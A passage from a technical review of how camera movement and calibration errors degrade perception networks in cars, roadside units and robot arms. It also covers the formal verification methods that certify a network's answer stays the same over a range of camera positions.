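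Keeping an object's past positions does not cause this delay. A tracker can record that something is moving sideways into the road without first classifying it as a bicycle or a vehicle, and the car can slow down for either. An engineer can also have the system treat an object as a hazard after one frame but dismiss it only after several frames agree. This causes more unnecessary braking, which Uber was trying to avoid.

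Voting is much easier when nothing in the scene is moving. Im and colleagues' method takes 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 exposures, and a car at 45 mph would travel 48 metres in that time. Im and colleagues recommend the method for static work such as inspection and security cameras, and they found that six exposures kept most of the benefit.

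## Moved cameras in simulation: object recognition, driving and robots

A simulator lets researchers move a camera by exactly one centimetre without changing anything else. The scene is a three-dimensional computer model, so they can pause it at any moment, move the camera and render the same moment again. The new image has the correct parallax, which an edited photograph lacks. The simulator also provides the correct answer for every image, and a simulated robot can attempt a task thousands of times without breaking anything.

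### Recognising objects from another angle

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on computer-drawn objects. The networks easily recognised the objects in their usual poses but mislabelled them in 97% of all possible poses. Many of those poses are strange, such as a school bus lying on its side, and a camera on a vehicle would rarely capture them. The 97% figure therefore mostly reflects unfamiliar views, although the paper also reports that slight rotations could cause errors.

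In the 2021 paper *Small In-Distribution Changes in 3D Perspective and Lighting Fool Both CNNs and Transformers*, Madan and colleagues trained networks on half a million computer-generated images in which the camera and lights varied evenly, so that no viewpoint was rarer than another. They then took images the networks classified correctly and used a program to search for nearby camera positions that would make the networks fail. The search succeeded in 71% of cases with changes of less than 3.6% in the camera's settings. Searching over lighting instead succeeded in 33%.

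Networks designed to be stable under two-dimensional image shifts also failed. When a camera moves around a car, the near headlight grows, the far one shrinks and part of the door disappears, so shifting the old image cannot produce the new one.

The 71% is a worst-case result, not a flip rate, but it suggests that training on evenly varied views doesn't remove every failure near a familiar view.

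### Driving: a new view or wrong extrinsics

Many driving systems with several cameras build a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. To fill in each square, the program uses each camera's extrinsics (its position and orientation) to calculate where the square appears in that camera's image, then collects the network's output at that location.

If a mechanic moves a camera and updates its extrinsics, the program uses the right part of the image, but the network may not have been trained on images from the new angle. If nobody updates the extrinsics, the program uses the wrong part of the image and puts the objects it detects in the wrong place on the map. An unnoticed knock can cause both faults. Recalibration corrects the extrinsics but doesn't help a network that can't handle the new angle, so engineers need to know which faults they have.

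In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wrong extrinsics by changing the stored extrinsics in nuScenes, a collection of recordings from a car with six cameras, and leaving the images unchanged. The nuScenes score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed. In the table, five of the six cameras have wrong extrinsics, and each of the five also has a position error of up to 10 cm along each axis.

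| Largest rotation error about each axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| 3° | 0.472 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| 6° | 0.401 | 0.436 | 0.446 |
| 15° | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.397 |

The score of BEVFormer, a widely used detector, falls by 0.016 to 0.020 for each degree of the rotation limit, or 3% to 4% of its normal score. The rotation errors are spread evenly up to the limit, so the average error about each axis is half the limit, and the loss per degree of average error is about twice as large. Some of the loss comes from the 10 cm position errors. When only the front camera had errors, with a limit of 3°, BEVFormer's score fell by 0.019.

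These errors change from one picture to the next, as they would on a vibrating mount. A camera that has slipped keeps the same error, so Pan and colleagues also tested with every error fixed at the limit. At 15°, NCGR scored 0.337 with fixed errors, compared with 0.397 when the errors varied.

NCGR is a modified version of BEVFormer. For each map square and camera, it estimates a small correction and shifts the point sampled in the image by that amount. Switching the corrections off reduced the five-camera score at 15° from 0.397 to 0.343. The corrections add about 6% to the processing time. CAPE, which relies less on exact extrinsics, did better with small errors, so the best choice depends on how large an error the engineer expects.

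Detection from roadside cameras can degrade more because the vehicles are much further away. Du, He and Lu (2026), in *RECO*, tested detectors that locate cars from a single camera on a pole. They rotated the camera's stored direction left or right by a fixed amount and added random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paper gives no unit for these rotations, but they are presumably in degrees. The scores are out of 100.

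| Detector | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | 18.0 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 10.3 |
| BEVHeight++ | 13.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 | 52.6 | 16.5 |
| RECO | 49.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.4 |

BEVHeight loses 11 to 16 points with the first degree and about 40 more with the second. Geometry explains much of this steep fall. A detection counts only if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of their combined volume. If a box of width w is off by d to the side, the shared fraction is

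$$\frac{w-d}{w+d}\ge\frac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\le\frac{w}{3}$$

For a car 1.8 m wide driving towards the camera, the limit is 0.6 m. An error of 1° moves the box that far at 34 m, and an error of 2° at 17 m. Beyond those distances, an otherwise perfect detector fails on such cars. The nuScenes score falls more gradually, partly because it accepts a detection when its centre is close enough to the true one, with limits of up to 4 m.

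RECO estimates one correction to the extrinsics for nearby objects and another for distant ones, then blends the two smoothly around a boundary. Du and colleagues explain that one correction can't suit both because position errors matter most close to the camera and rotation errors matter most far away. When they tried a single correction for the whole scene, the detector became almost completely insensitive to the shifts, but only because it did equally poorly at all of them, scoring about 33 even at zero shift, where the uncorrected detector scored 68.

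All these errors are far larger than the 0.057-degree slip of a loose bracket. If the camera's stored direction is off by that much to the left or right, an object 50 m away is misplaced by only 5 cm. An up or down tilt of the same size is more serious for systems that estimate distance from the road surface, because it can change a 50 m estimate by 1.7 m, as calculated earlier.

### Robot arms and LIBERO-Plus

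The most widely used test of moved cameras for robots comes from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around, such as pushing a plate to the front of a stove. LIBERO-Plus tests vision-language-action models under seven kinds of change:

| Change | What varies |
|---|---|
| Camera | Position, direction and distance of the camera that watches the scene |
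| Robot | Joint angles of the arm at the start |
| Instruction | Wording of the task |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor and table |
| Noise | Blur, fog and distortion in the image |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object in a different place |

The camera changes in the paper's appendix are mostly large, although Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. One kind turns the camera by 2° to 10° without moving it. Another moves it back to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance. The third, which makes up 992 of the 1,599 camera tests, moves it around the scene by 15° to 75°.

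The next table gives the share of tasks completed under each change. Five of the six models have nearly the same normal success rate.

| Model | Normal | Camera | Robot | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
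| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |

Models with normal success rates between 94% and 98% have camera scores from 4% to 60%. π0-fast has the lowest normal score of the models listed and the highest camera score. An engineer who chose a model by its normal score could easily pick one that stops working when somebody moves the camera to another side of the table.

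The relatively high scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because rewording has little effect on a model that doesn't use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the models usually went for the original one.

### What the wrist camera does

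OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the hand and shows what the hand is about to grasp. LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so the model still receives one familiar view. A version trained without the wrist camera scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the version with it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the scene camera's images with black frames. Three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks. A model can therefore score well when the scene camera moves because it relies on its wrist camera, not because it copes with an unfamiliar view of the scene.

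That is a legitimate way to build a robot, and adding a second camera may be easier than retraining a model. But a wrist camera can also come loose, and it gets knocked more often than one on a tripod. LIBERO-Plus doesn't test whether models still work after the wrist camera has moved out of position.

### How far to trust the camera scores

π0's low score with moved cameras, one of the best-known results, may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists the published camera score as 13.8% but also reports a new run that scored 61.0%. The normal scores were similar, at 94.2% and 91.3%. Until someone explains the gap, the low camera score is weak evidence about the model's design.

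The published score also differs slightly from the 15.8% in the table because the final benchmark contains harder tasks. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 tasks and removed those that all or nearly all of their baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030. Removing the easy tasks makes models easier to compare, but it exaggerates how often a randomly chosen camera change would cause a failure.

They also sort the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models succeeded. Success falls steeply from one level to the next because of how the levels are defined. The levels don't correspond to degrees or centimetres, so an engineer can't use them to find out how far a camera can move before the robot starts to fail.

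Newer models do better, though moved cameras remain difficult. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, the highest success rates with a moved camera are 75.8% for Cosmos Policy and 75.4% for π0.5, a successor to π0. X-VLA completes 98.1% of the normal tasks but only 23.4% with a moved camera. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, the highest success rate with a moved camera is 45.6%.

Several changes together do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Let s<sub>0</sub> be the normal success rate, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> the rates under each change alone, and s<sub>12</sub> the rate under both. If the changes acted independently, then

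$$s_{12}=\frac{s_1 s_2}{s_0}$$

If the effects of moving the camera and changing the lighting were independent, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed about 53% of the time with both changes (59.7 × 85.8 / 97.1). Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each combination of changes they studied and found that success was consistently lower than independence predicts. A robot that passes separate tests for camera position and lighting may therefore still fail when both change.

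### Training on one moment seen from two cameras

The simplest remedy is to train on more camera positions. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes, and its camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras were only 5° away from the test cameras, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle positions far from those it trained on.

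Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reset a simulator to moments from 2,000 recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment from the normal camera and from a moved one, producing 338,575 pairs of images. The robot and the objects are in the same place in both images of a pair, so the robot's correct movement is also the same.

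The researchers trained π0.5 on these pairs. The model produces a movement by starting from random numbers ε and changing them step by step until they form a command. At each step, the network outputs a velocity v, which determines how the numbers change. If the demonstrated movement is a, the correct velocity is u = ε − a. For the normal view (v<sub>0</sub>) and the moved view (v<sub>p</sub>), the training penalty is

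$$L=\tfrac12\big(\lVert v_0-u\rVert^2+\lVert v_p-u\rVert^2\big)+\lambda\,\lVert v_p-v_0\rVert^2$$

The part in brackets penalises wrong outputs. The last part, the consistency loss, penalises outputs that differ between the two views, and λ sets its weight. Writing v̄ for the average of the two outputs and δ for half the difference between them turns the formula into

$$L=\lVert \bar v-u\rVert^2+(1+4\lambda)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

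The consistency loss only increases the penalty for disagreement between the views, without giving the model a new target. In the program, the two parts average over different numbers of outputs, which raises the weight on disagreement from 1 to about 2.8.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and the model outputs 9 for one view and 13 for the other. The average is 11, which is wrong by 1, and each output is 2 away from the average. Without the consistency loss, the penalty is 1 + 4 = 5. With it, the penalty is 1 + 2.8 × 4 = 12.2. If the model outputs 11 for both views, the penalty is 1 with or without the consistency loss.

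| Training | Normal camera | All moved cameras | Moved back | Moved around the scene | Turned 2° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view only | 91.1% | 16.8% | 1.1% | 13.2% | 45.7% |
| Pairs, without consistency loss | 93.6% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Pairs, with consistency loss | 94.2% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 87.9% | 90.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the paired images, which raise the score for moved cameras by 63 percentage points. The consistency loss adds another 7.4 points, reducing failures from 20.2% to 12.8%, without reducing performance with the normal camera. The result held in all three training runs.

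The last column is the most relevant to a loose camera. Turning the camera by 2° to 10° halved the success rate of the model trained on one view, and training on pairs recovered nearly all of the loss. Huang and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus scores. Their one-view model and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera both score 16.8% by coincidence.

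In a control experiment, applying the consistency loss to pairs of images from different moments reduced success to 25.8% with moved cameras and 50.8% with the normal camera. The loss pushed the model to make the same movement regardless of what the robot and the objects were doing. The method works only if both images call for the same movement, which rules out most existing recordings from a single camera.

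The consistency loss does not always help outside the range of training views. When the researchers removed some camera positions from the training pairs, the loss still helped at unfamiliar distances, at larger turns and further around the scene. But after training with the camera raised by 8°, the model with the consistency loss did worse than the one without it when the camera was raised by 15°. Its success with the normal camera also fell in these runs. If an engineer expects a camera to move vertically, the training pairs should cover the full vertical range.

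A smaller test on a real robot supports the method. Huang and colleagues recorded demonstrations with three synchronised cameras, then tested three tasks from three new camera positions. The consistency loss raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. From the familiar positions, the two versions did about equally well, with 80 and 79 successes. From the new positions, the robot closed a laptop lid every time but lifted headphones off a stand in only 14 of 30 attempts. Those failures often happened because the camera couldn't see the thin headband clearly.

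### When a command should turn with the camera

Huang and colleagues ask for invariance, which is correct for commands in the robot's base frame, but commands in the camera's frame may need equivariance.

Suppose the hand has to move 10 cm forward in the camera's frame. If the camera turns 15° to the left, the same movement becomes 9.7 cm forward and 2.6 cm to the right in that frame. A robot that still moved 10 cm forward in the camera's frame would miss its target by 2.6 cm. For a turn of 0.057°, the error would be only 0.1 mm.

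Moving the camera without turning it has a different effect. A point at p<sub>c</sub> in the camera's frame is at

$$p_b=R\,p_c+\tau$$

in the robot's frame, where R is the camera's rotation and τ is its position. For a movement from one point to another, the position cancels out:

$$\Delta p_b=(R\,p_c'+\tau)-(R\,p_c+\tau)=R\,\Delta p_c$$

A command such as "move 10 cm forward" therefore depends only on the camera's direction, while "go to this point" also depends on its position.

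| Type of command | Camera moves without turning | Camera turns |
|---|---|---|
| Any command in the robot's frame | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Movement in the camera's frame | Stays the same | Turns with the frame |
| Target point in the camera's frame | Changes | Changes |

The table assumes that the robot and the objects stay where they are. If the whole robot turns, commands in its own frame have to change as well. The signal to open or close the gripper has no direction, so it stays the same in every case.

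*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CamVLA, a model built around this calculation. It estimates both the movement in the camera's frame and the camera's rotation R from one image, then multiplies the two to get the command for the robot. Training requires the extrinsics, but nobody has to measure them after moving the camera.

In simulation, models were trained with cameras placed every 15° around the robot and tested with cameras in between, at most 5° from a training position. CamVLA raised the average success rate from 33.2% to 51.4% for the robot model π0, and from 28.4% to 38.4% for another, GR00T N1.7.

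They also added errors to the true camera rotation to test how accurate the estimate has to be. Success fell from 64.0% to 63.3% with an error of 1° and to 58.7% with an error of 5°. The robot tolerates such errors because it keeps taking new pictures and can correct its course. But the direction of the error changed at random each time the model planned a new movement, so the errors partly cancelled out. A badly calibrated camera would cause a constant error, which could do more harm.

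On a real robot arm, they trained with five camera positions, then moved three of the cameras around the robot. Each result below comes from 300 attempts.

| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

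Models with CamVLA succeed more often at every camera position, but much of that advantage exists before the camera moves. After a 5° move, π0's success rate fell by 10 percentage points without CamVLA and 11 with it, so CamVLA didn't make π0 less sensitive to that change. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell by 13 points without CamVLA and 8 with it. CamVLA's estimate of the camera's rotation was also less accurate after a larger move, with an average error of 9.4° at 15° compared with 2.5° at the original positions.

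In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses a new local frame at every step, and this frame doesn't have to be the camera's. The movement that pulls open a drawer changes in the robot's frame when the drawer faces another way, but it can stay the same in a frame that turns with the drawer. The model builds its movement from a small set of learned patterns in the chosen frame, then converts it to a fixed frame.

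This model scored 69.7% with moved cameras on LIBERO-Plus, ten points more than OpenVLA-OFT. The gain was larger when the arm started in an unusual position, at 66.0% versus 37.2%. The training doesn't force the model to choose the same frame from two camera positions, so the method doesn't guarantee the same command from both. In the comparison in *ΔWAM*, π0.5, which has no such frame, scored higher with moved cameras.

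### How small the tested changes are

To judge the effect of a loose camera bracket, an engineer needs results for rotations of a fraction of a degree or shifts of about a centimetre, but most of these tests use much larger changes.

| Test | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Car cameras, wrong extrinsics | Up to 3°, 6° or 15° about each axis, plus up to 10 cm |
| Roadside camera, wrong extrinsics | Shifts of 1 and 2, probably degrees, plus jitter |
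| LIBERO-Plus, camera turned | 2° to 10° |
| LIBERO-Plus, camera moved around the scene | 15° to 75° |
| Real arm with CamVLA | 5° to 15° around the robot |

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, even the smallest turn in LIBERO-Plus shifts the image by 35 pixels. A camera one metre from a robot has to move almost 9 cm to go 5° around it. These tests are useful for someone who removes a camera and puts it back by eye, or who sets up the same robot in another room. They can't establish whether a one-pixel shift is harmless or dangerous.

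A simulator could easily produce the smaller changes. Researchers could start a task from the same state with the camera turned by 0.05°, 0.1° and 0.2°, and count how often the outcome changes. The robot results above are all success rates, which don't show which attempts changed from failure to success. Testing a list of positions would still leave the ones in between unchecked. Formal proofs are meant to cover those as well.

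### Differences from real hardware

In the robot simulations, the camera usually moves before the task begins and then stays still. A camera on a loose mount moves during the task, so the model receives a series of images from slightly different viewpoints. Li and colleagues show their robot working while a person holds and moves the camera, but they give no success rate for this demonstration.

When a real camera moves, blur and exposure change too. Many sensors also record an image row by row, so fast vibration makes straight lines look bent. LIBERO-Plus includes blur, but applies it independently of camera movement. Simulated objects also have simpler surfaces than real ones, and simulated contact between a gripper and an object is only approximate, which matters for tasks that depend on a few millimetres.

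Moving the camera causes many failures both in simulation and on real arms, and better training prevents some of them. The size of the loss varies a lot with the set-up. In simulation, π0 trained on one view fell from 65.3% to 6.3% when tested with a camera 15° away. On the real arm, after training with five cameras, it fell from 63.3% to 16.0% over the same angle. The robots, tasks and training all differed, so these two results can't show how much of the difference between the two drops comes from the simulator.

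A simulator also can't determine how far a particular camera will move, so engineers have to measure that on the machine before choosing a range to simulate.

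## Proofs that cover a range of camera positions

A formal proof covers one picture and a stated range of camera movement, such as any turn of up to 0.2 degrees. It shows that the network's answer stays the same at every position in that range, including positions nobody tested. Researchers call such a result a certificate and a program that searches for one a verifier.

### Tracking every possible output at once

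A verifier works with ranges of numbers instead of single pictures. Suppose a tiny network takes two pixel values, x and y, and calculates the score 2x − y. A positive score means "elephant" and a negative one means "cow". As the camera moves, x stays between 0.5 and 0.6, and y stays between 0.3 and 0.4. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. The score is always positive, so the label is "elephant" at every camera position in the range.

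These limits are wider than they need to be. The score of 0.6 requires x = 0.5 and y = 0.4 at the same moment, which the camera may never produce. If a single movement changes both pixels so that y = x − 0.2, the score is 2x − (x − 0.2) = x + 0.2, which lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Bounding each pixel separately made the range three times as wide as necessary. If the label switched at 0.65 instead of zero, the separate bounds would fail to prove that the label stays the same, even though it does. A real picture has thousands of pixels, so separate bounds can lose much more precision.

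In a real network, the verifier passes the ranges through one layer after another, a process called bound propagation. Weighted sums are easy to handle, but the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is harder because its graph has a bend. If its input lies between −1 and 3, many verifiers enclose the bent line in a triangle. The triangle includes outputs that the ReLU can't produce, such as 0.75 for an input of 0, and these errors grow from layer to layer. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can treat negative and positive inputs as separate cases, because the ReLU is a straight line in each. This method, called branch and bound, is slow because every split can double the number of cases.

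A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the network's label changes.

### From a camera movement to a proof

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, applied this approach to cameras that look at flat surfaces. Their method has six steps:

1. Write the homography between the old and new views as a formula in the camera's movement.
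2. For each pixel of the new picture, run the homography backwards to find where it came from in the original, and blend the four pixels around that point. This gives the pixel's brightness as a function of the movement.
3. Calculate the fastest rate at which that brightness can change. The formula contains a division, so first check that the divisor never reaches zero within the range.
4. Calculate the brightness at several sample positions, and fit straight lines below and above it.
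5. Work out how far the true brightness could cross those lines between the samples, and move the lines outward by that amount.
6. Give the lines for all the pixels to a network verifier.

The homography in the first step is

$$H=K\left(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

K holds the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its movement, and n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. When the camera only turns, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula. For a turn of ψ to one side, the pixel in column u of the new picture comes from column

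$$u_0=x_c+f\tan\!\left(\psi+\arctan\frac{u-x_c}{f}\right)$$

of the original, where x<sub>c</sub> is the centre column. This is a shorter form of the formula in the paper. The division in the third step causes trouble only at turns of 72 degrees or more in the researchers' tests.

The fifth step turns samples into a proof. Suppose a lower line touches the true brightness at two positions 0.1 degrees apart, and the gap between the line and the brightness can't change faster than 0.4 per degree. Every position in between is within 0.05 degrees of one of those two, so the line can exceed the brightness by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.02 keeps it at or below the true brightness across the whole interval. Smaller intervals give tighter lines but take longer to compute.

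Every line is a function of the same camera movement, so the verifier accounts for the fact that the pixels change together, as it did with y = x − 0.2.

The method suits road signs, road markings and runways. For a camera that only turns, the geometry is correct for any scene. The proof assumes that software has removed any lens distortion and that nothing blocks the view of the surface. It also relies on invented content for the strip that enters at the edge of the picture. Durand and colleagues tested small photographs from CIFAR-10 with camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees. They proved 34% of labels stable when they filled the strip with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture's own content.

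They describe their work as the first formal verification of such perspective changes. An earlier system, NNLander-VeriF, derived limits on the image from a continuous range of camera poses, but only through simple image transformations, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025).

### What the proofs found

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows how often they could prove that a correct label stays the same.

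| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns sideways by up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Tilts up or down by up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Rolls by up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Moves forward by up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moves sideways by up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moves vertically by up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The degrees and metres are nominal, because a handwritten digit has no real camera position and the researchers had to choose a focal length. For digits, the share of proved labels fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1 degree to 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees and zero for turns of up to 10.

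On a laptop, computing the pixel bounds for a digit took an average of 42 seconds, and checking the network took 8. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the bounds took 31 minutes and the network check took 41 seconds. For traffic signs, the bounds took about 5 minutes and the network check 89, and 178 attempts ran out of time. The new program is still up to 89% faster than the method it builds on, which handled only two-dimensional changes such as rotating the picture.

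The zeros for traffic signs are probably due more to a fragile network than to loose bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a group of traffic-sign networks that includes this one. The best verifier found counterexamples in 36 of 45 tests with small changes to pixel values, and no verifier proved any label stable.

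Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot choose between landing and going around. It was right on about 90% of its test pictures. They could prove that its answer would stay the same for 16% of the correctly labelled pictures when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when the camera turned by up to 1 degree. They conclude that even a simple classifier is vulnerable to camera motion.

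The result for turning is plausible because the network's images are only 32 pixels wide. With the 53-degree field of view used earlier, a 1-degree turn shifts the image by about half a pixel.

The 10 cm result is harder to interpret. With the same field of view, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 300 m away by a hundredth of a pixel, which changes no pixel of the runway by more than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the fifth step used a tolerance of 0.01, so every line had at least that much slack. If the runway test used the same setting, the slack was as large as the movement's real effect, and the verifier was largely testing whether the network could withstand small arbitrary changes to every pixel. Networks without special training often can't. The 84% of pictures without a proof may include many whose label never changes,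 and rendering some of them from positions 10 cm apart would help show how many.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Two older methods can handle scenes with depth. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues introduced camera-motion smoothing in 2022 and pixel-wise smoothing in 2023. Both give guarantees for a new classifier built around the network, not for the network itself.

In camera-motion smoothing, a program renders the scene from many random camera positions near the current one, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If the camera really does move a little, the cloud of random positions moves with it but still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the most common label can't change abruptly. For movement along one axis, the standard formula for the safe distance is

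$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the random movements, p is the share of positions that give the winning label, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.1 degrees and the network outputs "elephant" for all 1,000 random turns. We can then be 99.9% confident that at least 99.3% of all such random turns would produce that label. The formula gives 0.1 × 2.46, so the label holds for any turn of up to about 0.25 degrees. The guarantee is statistical, because there is a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading.

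Rendering so many views takes a lot of computation. Pixel-wise smoothing instead adds the random noise to pixel values, and uses a grid of rendered views spaced closely enough that every view in between is nearly the same as one on the grid.

Smoothing works with networks of any size because the program only has to run them. However, Durand and colleagues point out that both methods need a point cloud, a detailed three-dimensional map of the scene. A robot in a mapped warehouse could have one, but a car on an unfamiliar road usually would not.

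### Certified estimates of the camera's own position

An engineer could also try to locate the camera and correct for any movement. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses one picture of an object whose exact shape is known to calculate a set of positions and orientations that must contain the true one.

Before the machine is used, the program divides the possible camera poses into boxes and works out which pixels the object could cover from anywhere in each box. When a picture arrives, the program discards every box from which the camera could not have taken it, then uses the corners of the object to trim the remaining boxes.

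The guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the number of wrong pixels stays within a fixed limit and no pixels are missing along the object's edges. The researchers used an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and so detects edges well. For their real recordings, they set the limit at 1% of pixels, based on their experience with the camera.

The calculated set contained the true pose for all 100 simulated views of a runway and all 138 real pictures of a road sign. After basic noise removal, the calculation took about two seconds per real picture, and the set filled an average of 1.17% of the volume searched. Because a pose has six dimensions, a set that fills about 1.2% of the volume can be 48% as wide as the search range in every direction. The search allowed a metre of sideways movement, so if the set shrinks evenly, it still spans about half a metre. That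 is precise enough to know roughly where a vehicle is, but not to detect a bracket that has slipped by 0.057 degrees.

### Bounds on a robot's movements

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a robot's command can change when the camera shifts. The camera can rotate up to 1 degree about each of three axes and move up to 1 mm along each, so the possible shifts form a six-dimensional box. These shifts are smaller than almost all of those in the robot tests described earlier.

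The network that processes the images is too large for useful bound propagation, so the researchers leave it unchanged and use it to summarise each image in 32 numbers. They measure how much camera shifts typically change those numbers, then propagate a range of that size through the much smaller network that produces the commands. Training penalises wide output ranges.

The final guarantee comes from sampling. The researchers simulated 200 starting situations for a task in which a robot puts a bowl in a drawer. They applied one random camera shift to each and recorded the largest resulting change in any movement command. They then set the limit at the second-largest of the 200 results. For a new situation and a new random shift of the same kind, the largest change stays within this limit with at least 99% probability.

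With ordinary training, the median limit over three training runs was 0.191, in the units of the robot's commands. The new training reduced it to 0.111. Training the model to agree across views, which is similar to the consistency loss in the previous section, gave 0.201. The new method is not yet broadly useful, because across ten tasks, only three of the robots trained this way met the researchers' own standard of 85% success.

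A 99% guarantee over random shifts can also hold when there is a large group of bad camera positions. A smaller box, 46% as wide as the full one in every direction, contains only 1% of the positions, so the commands could exceed the limit everywhere inside it without breaking the guarantee. This might be acceptable for a camera that vibrates around its normal position, but a camera that slips into the bad region and stays there would cause constant errors.

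| Method | What it covers | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Homography verification | A network's label for one picture of a flat surface, or of any scene if the camera only turns | Deterministic |
| Camera-motion and pixel-wise smoothing | The label from a smoothed classifier in a mapped scene | Statistical |
| Certified pose estimation | The camera's position and orientation relative to a known object | Deterministic, within a noise budget |
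| Robot action bounds | Change in the commands for a random situation and camera shift | Statistical |

### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest that compares verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 VGG-16 problems, proving that small changes to the input, ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 values, could not change the classification.

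Vision transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the contest had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, far fewer than DINOv2 has. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 labels stable when each pixel value could change by 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so this result needs checking.

Most of these problems allow small arbitrary changes to pixel values, not camera movement. The exception, MetaRoom, uses indoor scenes and gives a separate range of values for each pixel as the camera moves. The best verifiers proved that 93 of its 100 labels stay the same and found counterexamples for six. But the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the slipped bracket turns the camera more than 200 times as far.

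Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the contest, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Vibecheck came second and gave no such answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs don't cover the rounding differences described earlier. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

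### Limits of a proof

Like any measure of stability, a proof can apply to a wrong answer. Durand and colleagues avoided this by attempting proofs only for correct labels, but correct labels are not available when a machine is in use.

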